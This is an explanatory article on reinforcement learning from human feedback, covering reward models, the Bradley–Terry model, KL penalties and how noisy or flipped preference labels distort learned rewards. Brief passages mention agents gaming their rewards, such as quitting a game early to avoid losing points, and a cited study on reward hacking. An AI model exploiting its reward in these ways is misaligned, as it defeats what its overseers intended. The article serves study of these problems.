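# Learning reward functions from noisy human feedback, and what it achieves

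## What does it mean to learn a reward function from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on tasks where nobody can write down what counts as success. People compare or rate samples of the system's behaviour. Engineers fit a statistical model to these judgements so that it can score any behaviour, including behaviour no person has looked at. They then train the system to score well. Researchers developed the method on small control problems, scaled it up on video games and simulated robots, and from 2019 applied it to large language models. It became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

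RLHF is now one of several stages in what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls "post-training", the work that begins once a language model has learned to predict text. One stage teaches the model to answer questions by imitating good answers. Another rewards it for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. RLHF is used for qualities that people notice at once but struggle to define, such as tone, tact and usefulness.

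### States, actions, policy and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment's state changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

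Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The reward function is the only specification of the task, and no programmer writes a rule for when to heat the room. The policy starts out flipping the switch at random, and after many rounds of trial and error it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

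A thermostat's reward function fits on one line. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the harder example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear how anyone would define "clean" in terms of camera pixels. A rough substitute is risky, because training finds whatever behaviour maximises the substitute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of this, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

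Written language has the same difficulty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted a model that writes good summaries. The standard automatic metric, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference, but it correlates poorly with human judgements of quality. Training the model to imitate human summaries is also flawed, because the usual objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing an unexpected synonym, and it pushes the model to reproduce the dataset's bad examples as well as its good ones.

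People who cannot write a reward function can still recognise good behaviour, sometimes including behaviour they could not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged that having a person score all of it would take too much human time. They instead had people judge a small sample, fitted a reward model to those judgements, and used the model to score the rest.

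The usual mathematics of learning a reward function assumes that a true reward, $r^*$, exists. The learner never observes $r^*$, but people's answers reflect it with some error. The reward model, $r_\theta$, is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that estimates $r^*$. The derivations below assume that human wishes take this form, though whether they do is a separate and harder question.

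### How a language model fits the picture

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model is already a policy in the technical sense, with the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action.

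The resulting problem is simpler than the thermostat's. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the response, so each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward for the whole response. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit. Discounting is unnecessary because there are no later rewards.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | state | the prompt |
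| $y$ | action | the complete response |
| $\pi(y \mid x)$ | policy | the probability of that response to that prompt |
| $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | reference policy | the model before reinforcement learning |
| $r^*(x,y)$ | true reward | how good the response really is, by assumption |
| $r_\theta(x,y)$ | reward model | the fitted estimate of that quality |

Training then runs in a loop. The current policy produces several responses to each of many prompts, and people compare them. Engineers fit the reward model to these comparisons, then train the policy to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. They can then sample from the new policy and repeat the process.

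OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how much human feedback this can involve. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI first trained the model to imitate demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. About 40 contractors did the labelling.

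### From a comparison to a probability

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. The learner receives the prompt, the two responses and a single bit recording which response the user preferred.

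To learn from that bit, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form every item has a positive strength, and an item wins a comparison with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the reward is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

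$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The link function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a person will choose the first response. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

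The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and engineers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

Fitting means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, that amounts to minimising the average, over all comparisons in the dataset, of the loss

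$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 1 and the Zuma answer a score of 0. It predicts that a person will choose the Ramaphosa answer with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If the person does, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If they choose the Zuma answer, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. The less expected choice gives a larger loss, and the difference always equals the gap between the scores, which is 1 here.

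Labellers are quite inconsistent at a gap of 1, where two who chose independently would agree only 61% of the time. The labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which would imply a gap of roughly 1.6 if every pair had the same gap.

### What one gradient step does

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. For the Bradley–Terry loss the gradient has a simple form:

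$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r).$$

A step therefore raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite outcome. Suppose the two scores are themselves the parameters, starting at 1 and 0, and the step size is 0.1, so that each score changes by 0.1 times that probability. If the label agrees with the model's prediction, the probability of the opposite outcome was 0.27, so the scores move to 1.027 and −0.027, and the predicted probability that the first response is preferred rises from 0.73 to 0.74. If the label disagrees, the probability of the opposite outcome was 0.73, so the scores move to 0.927 and 0.073, and the prediction falls to 0.70.

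Because these pushes are unequal, a reward model can learn the size of a difference from yes-or-no answers. If people choose the first response 73% of the time, small upward pushes occur 73% of the time and larger downward ones 27% of the time. They cancel on average, so the gap stays near 1. If people always chose the first response, there would be no downward pushes and the gap would keep growing, though ever more slowly.

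The weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.5 when the two scores tie and approaches 1 when the model is confident and the label contradicts it. A careless click on an easy pair therefore gets more weight than an honest answer on a close one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast, single-pass models, describes the weight as concentrating on hard examples, with the largest gradients where the two scores are close, but this is true only of pairs the model already ranks as the label does. Christiano and colleagues reduced the effect of careless answers by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

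### Turning a language model into a reward model

The reward model has to read a prompt and a response and return one number. Since that requires some understanding of language, engineers start from a model that already has it. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, a vector, for every token. The last of these vectors, the final hidden state, normally feeds an output layer that gives a score to each token in the vocabulary, some 50,000 of them in GPT-2. To build a reward model, engineers remove that output layer and put in its place a scalar head, which produces a single number:

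$$r_\theta(x,y) = w^\top h_{\mathrm{last}}(x,y) + b.$$

Here $h_{\mathrm{last}}$ is the final hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ is a vector of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant that cancels in every comparison. The last token is used because these models process text from left to right, so only its vector can depend on the entire text. That vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The head starts with random weights, and the rest of the network starts with the weights it learned from text. Training adjusts all of them together, usually in a single pass through the comparisons, because a second pass tends to overfit.

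The reward model can be smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training the larger reward models could be unstable. To get more comparisons from each labeller, OpenAI asked for rankings of four to nine responses at a time, which yield between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. When engineers shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within one pass. Processing all the comparisons from a prompt together fixed this.

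The arithmetic becomes familiar if one freezes the pretrained network and trains the head alone. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the fixed vector of features that the network computes and $\eta$ for the weights on them, so that the reward is $\eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. The difference between two rewards is then

$$\eta^\top\big(\phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

and the Bradley–Terry fit is an ordinary logistic regression in which the inputs are feature differences. Anything that the two responses share, including every feature that depends on the prompt alone, subtracts out. The loss is convex in $\eta$, meaning that it has no false minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. Training the whole network gives up that guarantee in exchange for features that adapt to the task.

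A toy version of the South African example shows what this regression can and cannot learn. Suppose there are two features, whether the answer is correct and its length in tens of words. The preferred answer is correct and 33 words long, while the other is wrong and 2 words long, so the feature difference is (1, 3.1). A weight of 1 on correctness and 0 on length gives a reward gap of 1, and a weight of 0 on correctness and 0.32 on length gives about the same gap. Distinguishing between these weightings requires other comparisons, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Starting from zero weights, the first gradient step is proportional to the feature difference, so it adds about three times as much weight to length as to correctness, though the exact ratio depends on the units chosen for length. Real features number in the thousands and have no such convenient names, but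 a step taken on one pair still changes the scores of every other response with similar features. As a result, a reward model trained on a few thousand labels can score responses nobody has seen, but it can also learn to reward the wrong thing.

An alternative to the scalar head is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. Many of these judges compare responses in pairs, which takes a lot of compute during reinforcement learning because comparing every pair among 16 candidate responses requires 120 judgements. *IRPM* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry approach to train a generative judge that scores each response separately, so 16 candidates need only 16 assessments. This judge comes close to the leading pairwise judges on standard tests. Lambert, in a text dated November 2026, still finds that generative judges tend to score lower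 than conventional reward models on such tests.

### Training the policy without letting it wander

With a reward model in hand, engineers can score as many responses as they can afford to generate. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected between 5,000 and 60,000 human choices for their main experiments and then trained each policy on two million generated responses. The policy does not simply maximise the score, however. The standard objective is

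$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The outer $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$, and the inner one is an average over responses $y$ that the policy itself generates. The first term is thus the average score of the policy's own output. The second is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

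$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. To penalize it, training subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each sampled response, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times more likely than it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the score falls by 0.23. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference policy to get a higher score.

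Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing the policy when it moves away from the reference policy. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted to some degree. In earlier work on style, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers only about the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference policy partly defined the task.

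The search usually uses a policy-gradient algorithm, for many years most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO generates a batch of responses, computes their penalised scores, and compares each score with an estimate of the expected score for that prompt. It then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses slightly more probable and those of worse-than-expected responses slightly less probable, while limiting the size of each update. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

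As the policy changes during training, its responses become less like those that people compared, so the reward model's scores may become less reliable. To address this, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human choices on the policy's latest output and refitted the reward model 19 times. On a summarisation task, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had been trained only on the original model's output. On the simpler style tasks, refitting made no visible difference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the same idea, which it called "iterated online RLHF", to address a shortage of high-scoring responses in the reward model's training data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the iterated model, although it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For InstructGPT,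 most of the comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

### Other kinds of feedback

Comparisons are the most common form of feedback, but people can also give ratings, demonstrations or corrections. A rating scores a single response, say from 1 to 7. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, yet *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that a reward model fitted to ratings by least squares was about as accurate as one fitted to comparisons. A demonstration carries far more information than the single bit in a comparison, but it requires someone who can do the task, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Corrections fall between comparisons and demonstrations. A person edits a response or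 briefly takes over a robot's controls, and the learner can treat the result as a comparison in which the corrected version was preferred to the original.

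## What does noise in the feedback hide, and what does it reveal?

Suppose a labeller compares two summaries and picks the worse one. If the labeller's finger slipped, the error is random and independent of other labellers' slips, so such errors average out as labels accumulate. If the labeller mistook a confident tone for accuracy, other labellers will probably do the same, and more labels will only repeat this systematic error. If the labeller wants short summaries where most people want thorough ones, the choice reflects a disagreement rather than an error. The dataset records the same bit in all three cases. Asking the same person again on another day exposes some of the slips, but biases and tastes persist.

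Of these, random noise has the clearest theory, and up to a point a learner is better off with it than without it.

### What a judge who never errs cannot convey

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards 0, 1 and 3. A judge who never errs always prefers B to A and C to both, and would give the same answers if the rewards were 0, 1 and 1.5, or 0, 1 and 100. With the original rewards, a judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model prefers B to A 73% of the time and C to B 88% of the time. Applying the inverse logistic function to those frequencies recovers the reward gaps of 1 and 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that comparisons with this kind of noise carry cardinal information (how much better one option is), while noiseless comparisons carry only ordinal information (which one is better).

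The sizes of the reward differences matter because a policy spreads its probability over several responses. Suppose one policy always gives B and another gives A or C on a coin toss. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the coin-tossing policy is better, averaging 1.5 against 1. If C's reward is only 1.5, the coin-tossing policy averages 0.75 and is worse. An errorless judge would rank the single responses the same way in both cases, so the rankings can't show which policy is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly proves that in some tasks with many steps, if people always prefer the stretch of behaviour with the higher total reward, no model of their choices, random or deterministic, can recover an equivalent reward function.

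Errors help here only because their frequency depends on the gap. If a judge picked the worse option 20% of the time on every pair, the sizes of the gaps would be lost again. Very clear pairs are uninformative for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of a comparison, a standard measure of how much information an observation provides about a parameter. For the gap between two responses it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring the first, so it is 0.25 for a tie and 0.018 for a gap of 4. With a hundred answers about one pair, the standard error would therefore be about 0.23 for a gap of 1 and about 0.75 for a gap of 4.

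### Reliability and scale

Some people judge more carefully than others. The usual way to represent this is to multiply the gap by a reliability parameter, here written $\lambda$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the person answers at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the answers approach those of the errorless judge. But the data depend only on the product of $\lambda$ and the reward gap. A person with $\lambda = 2$ looking at a gap of 1 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and so does a person with $\lambda = 1$ looking at a gap of 2. Collecting more answers therefore can't show whether someone is judging small differences reliably or large ones unreliably. When two people judge the same pairs, we can estimate the ratio of their reliabilities. For example, if the log-odds are 2 for one person and 1 for the other on the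 same pair, the first person's $\lambda$ is twice the second's. The overall scale is still a convention, as is the zero point.

If the learner already knows $\lambda$, each answer from a judge carries $\lambda^2\sigma(\lambda)(1-\sigma(\lambda))$ of information about the size of a reward gap of 1. This peaks near $\lambda = 2.4$, where the judge picks the worse response about 8% of the time. A judge with $\lambda = 10$ almost never picks the worse response, but each answer carries about a hundredth as much information about the size of the gap.

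An unknown overall scale does little harm in RLHF, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the KL penalty, which engineers tune anyway. Reliability that varies by subject causes more trouble. Liu and colleagues point out that an annotator may be much more reliable on some types of prompt than on others, and they describe models that let $\lambda$ vary with the type of prompt. A learner that ignores this variation will treat judgments from annotators who know little law as evidence that legal answers hardly differ in quality. Using one KL penalty for all prompts then holds the policy back most on law, where the measured gaps in quality are smallest.

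### Labels that flip

Low reliability mostly affects close calls. A slip of the finger can spoil any comparison, however obvious. The simplest model of slips reverses each label with the same probability $q$, independently of everything else. Let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers the first response before any slip. The recorded label favours the first response if the person preferred it and no flip occurred, or if the person preferred the other and a flip did occur:

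$$\tilde p = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p) = q + (1-2q)\,p.$$

If the true preference probability is $p = 0.9$ and labels are flipped with probability $q = 0.2$, the recorded preference is $\tilde p = q + (1-2q)p = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. The true reward gap is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, but a learner that takes the labels at face value infers a gap of $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2q)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as $q$ is below one half, the majority of labels still favours the right response, so the learner ranks the pair correctly.

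The shrinkage is uneven, however. With $q = 0.2$, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57, a gap of 4 shrinks to 1.32, and no gap can appear larger than 1.39, because even in the most obvious comparison the better response gets only 80% of the labels. This can reverse the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose people compare three pairs, in which A is better than C by 4, B is better than D by 1.9, and D is better than C by 1.9. A is truly the best, 0.2 ahead of B, but the fitted rewards put A 1.32 above C and B 1.91 above C, so B ranks first. Collecting more labels for the same three pairs only increases the learner's confidence in this wrong order.

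Flips also make each label less informative. At a flip rate of $q$, they multiply the recorded preference's distance from 50% by $1-2q$. For close pairs, they leave the random scatter in the average of $n$ answers about the same, and that scatter shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Getting an equally clear signal therefore takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove that a policy with $d$ parameters, trained on $n$ comparisons with a known flip rate, has error at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2q}\sqrt{d/n}$, so keeping this bound fixed also takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many comparisons.

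| Flip rate $q$ | Recorded preference when $p = 0.9$ | Inferred gap | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |

The last column applies to close pairs. Measuring the size of a clear gap takes more answers, because the information comes from the rare answers that favor the less preferred option, and these can't be told apart from flipped ones. For the 90% pair, the Fisher information falls by a factor of about 6 at $q = 0.2$ and about 68 at $q = 0.4$.

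A learner that knows $q$ can undo the distortion, though not the loss of information. One way is to build the flips into the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. (Half of those random answers are right by luck, so this is a flip rate of 5%.) Chowdhury and colleagues instead correct the loss:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-q)\,L(\text{recorded label}) - q\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2q}.$$

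At $q = 0.2$, this is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for its opposite. When this loss is averaged over the flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving exactly the loss on clean labels. The paper derives this for direct preference optimisation and notes that it carries over to reward models.

A popular alternative, label smoothing, adds the second term where this formula subtracts it. Smoothing keeps a model from becoming overconfident, but it does not undo the effect of flips. On the 90% pair with $q = 0.2$, it shrinks the inferred gap a second time, from 1.05 to 0.59. In experiments on film-review text and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Chowdhury and colleagues found that their corrected loss withstood added flips better than smoothing or no correction. They assume that the learner knows $q$, but in practice they choose it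 by cross-validation.

### When some examples flip more than others

A single flip rate for all examples is implausible. Nearly anyone can see that a reply has ignored the question, but few people can find the broken step in a long proof. When $q$ varies across examples, the effect of the noise depends on which examples have their labels flipped.

Flipped labels do little harm if they fall mainly on pairs with similar rewards. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates noise by perturbing the rewards before comparing them, which mostly reverses such pairs. This is close to what the Bradley–Terry model already assumes. Flips do more damage when their probability $q$ depends on the subject matter. Suppose careful judges would split 90 to 10 on each of two pairs, one about tone with $q = 0.1$ and one about a proof with $q = 0.4$. The learner infers a reward gap of 1.52 for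 the first and 0.32 for the second, so correctness in proofs appears to matter about a fifth as much as tone. Where $q$ exceeds one half, most labels are wrong, so the error is systematic and more labels make the learner more certain of the wrong order.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss with a separate flip probability for each example. An example with probability 0.5 gets no weight. Above 0.5, the gradient can reverse, so that training treats the rejected response as the preferred one. A correction with one rate for the whole dataset cannot ignore or reverse individual examples in this way.

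Individual flip rates are hard to estimate because different values of $p$ and $q$ can produce the same share of labels. If 74% of labels favour a response, the explanation may be $p = 0.9$ with $q = 0.2$, $p = 0.8$ with $q = 0.1$, or $p = 0.74$ with no flips. A single rate for the whole dataset can in principle be inferred from the highest observed preferences, since none can exceed $1-q$. This doesn't work when each example has its own unconstrained rate.

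### How noisy are real datasets?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 48% of those in SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. In the other three datasets it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%. They conclude that noisy preferences are pervasive.

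Some of the flagged labels may be correct, because Cleanlab looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, and the classifier may be wrong. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples only as potentially noisy, and they report no check by people. They also score each response separately, while HH-RLHF consists of comparisons. Their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that they split each pair into one response labelled good and one labelled bad. If so, a good response that lost to a better one would be labelled bad, and a tool could be right to flag that label even though the person who compared the two responses made no mistake.

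Honest labelers can also produce many contrary labels when the options are close in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the noiseless order, even though every label came from the model that the learner assumes. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, although the paper's theory predicts the trend under noise only with more comparisons.

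Agreement between labellers is a more direct measure, but it is ambiguous in the same way. The 73% agreement that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT implies that, if all pairs are alike, about 16% of labels go against the majority view. That could mean every pair was a fairly close call, or every pair had an obvious answer and labellers slipped 16% of the time. So the 39% is best read as the share of HH-RLHF labels that one classifier could not account for, and it would be a mistake to use it as $q$ in the flip formula.

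The distinction matters because a common remedy is to discard suspect labels. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that noisier comparisons led to higher and more variable regret (the reward lost by relying on the fitted function), and it suggests filtering out ambiguous samples. Filtering removes slips, but it also removes the genuine 60–40 splits that could help a learner tell a small gap from a large one. Pan and colleagues use a subtler filter, which drops labels that disagree with those of similar texts. When they flipped 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, this filter cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. They acknowledge that the method relies on clean labels being more consistent than wrong ones, so systematic errors could pass the filter.

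### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Experimenters who add noise themselves know how much they added. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, where people rate how much better one response is than another on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They corrupted a growing share of these ratings in two ways. Random noise replaced a rating with one drawn uniformly from the seven levels. Shift noise moved it one level up or down with equal probability. The scores are average accuracies on RewardBench, a standard test in which the model has to score the better of two responses higher. Guessing gives about 0.5.

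| Share of ratings corrupted | Random replacement | Shift by one level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Replacing a rating at random does less damage than flipping it, because three of the seven levels favour the right response and a random rating therefore lands on one of them 43% of the time. Replacing half the ratings leaves half the signal, the same as flipping 25% of them, and replacing three quarters leaves a quarter. By the square rule, the roughly 8,700 ratings used with 75% replacement were equivalent to about 540 clean ones, and the model trained on them still scored 0.722.

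The authors call the shifts "systematic" and say their model's learned thresholds absorb the bias. But the shifts go up as often as down, so they introduce no bias except at the ends of the scale. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference, since a +1 becomes 0 or +2. A test of systematic error would have to move the ratings in a consistent direction, such as always towards the longer response. The shift column still helps to gauge chance variation. Its scores range from 0.808 to 0.846 in no particular order, so the drop to 0.804 at 25% random replacement may be partly due to chance.

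A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can also understate the harm from noise. In simulated control tasks, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that noisy preferences left this accuracy high but made the trained policy perform much worse. This happened even with two kinds of simulated noise where the reward model was at least as accurate as one trained on perfect labels. The noisy reward models matched the true reward well on the behaviour in the training data, but failed on the different behaviour that reinforcement learning produced.

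Changing the form of the reward model can help without an estimate of the flip rate. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from a small number of active non-negative factors, which makes it harder for the model to memorise odd labels. When trained on 40,000 comparisons with 40% label noise, their model improved on the plain Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7% and performed about as well as one trained with 10% to 20% noise.

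### Calibrating with a few clean labels

If we cannot estimate a separate flip rate for each example from noisy labels alone, we need other information. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of labels that experts have audited or that several people have repeated. In its experiments, this clean set is 5% of the training data.

The method works on single responses labelled good (1) or bad (0). Each response has two error rates: $a$, the chance that people mark it bad when it is good, and $b$, the chance that they mark it good when it is bad. A small network guesses both rates from the text. The method then converts each recorded label $\tilde z$ into an estimate of the clean one:

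$$\hat z = \frac{\tilde z - b}{1 - a - b}.$$

With $a = b = 0.2$, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. If 74% of the labels on similar responses are 1, the converted values average 0.9, which undoes the flip calculation above. If the guessed rates are wrong, the average is wrong too, and comparing it with clean labels shows by how much. CleanRM makes this comparison by matching the converted labels to clean labels on similar texts using optimal transport, a method for pairing up two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch is larger when the paired texts differ or their labels disagree. The network adjusts its guesses to reduce the total. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss like the one from Chowdhury and colleagues, with separate rates for each example.

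On HelpSteer, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) was −0.187 with no correction, which is worse than always predicting the average. It rose to 0.100 with one flip rate for all examples and to 0.343 with individual rates. The gains were smaller but in the same direction on the other two datasets. This is good evidence that a single rate is a poor approximation when the true rates vary, but weaker evidence about real labellers, because the noise was simulated. The researchers used a reward model's predictions to decide which labels to flip and how often.

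The method also requires every response to have one correct label that an auditor could supply. The paper's own example casts doubt on this assumption. It describes two suitable replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. If the "true" preference is for the practical reply, the paper treats a preference for the empathetic one as noise, though many people would call it a difference in taste.

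### When the link function is wrong or unknown

All of these corrections are built around the logistic curve, mostly because it is convenient. Other curves are possible, and the Thurstone model uses the normal distribution's. If people follow some other increasing curve $F$, a Bradley–Terry learner estimates each gap $\Delta$ as $\log\frac{F(\Delta)}{1-F(\Delta)}$. This preserves the order of every directly compared pair but distorts the sizes of the gaps. Uniform flips are a special case, with $F(\Delta) = q + (1-2q)\,\sigma(\Delta)$, so the example in which B overtook A also shows an error caused by the wrong link function.

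Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, do not choose a specific link function. They assume only that it is smooth and increasing, equals 50% when the two options are equal, and treats the options symmetrically. Their algorithm, called ZSPO in earlier versions, fits no reward model. It is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it improves the policy by trial and comparison without computing a gradient of the reward.

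1. Nudge the policy's parameters a small distance in a random direction $v$.
2. Generate $N$ pairs of batches of behaviour, with one batch in each pair from the current policy and one from the nudged policy.
3. Ask people which batch in each pair is better, and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters along $v$ if the nudged policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

For a small nudge, the nudged policy is better exactly when $v$ makes an angle of less than 90° with the true gradient. A single step may be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but over many random directions the perpendicular parts cancel and the steps follow the gradient on average. The algorithm doesn't use the size of the gap between the policies, so it doesn't need the curve that would convert votes into gap sizes.

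Noise still increases the number of votes needed. In Zhang and Ying's convergence bound, the error from voting shrinks as $1/\big(\sqrt{F'(0)}\,N^{1/4}\big)$, where $N$ is the number of votes and $F'(0)$ is the slope of the link function at a tie. Uniform flips at rate $q$ multiply that slope by $1-2q$, so keeping the error fixed takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many votes, which is again 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%.

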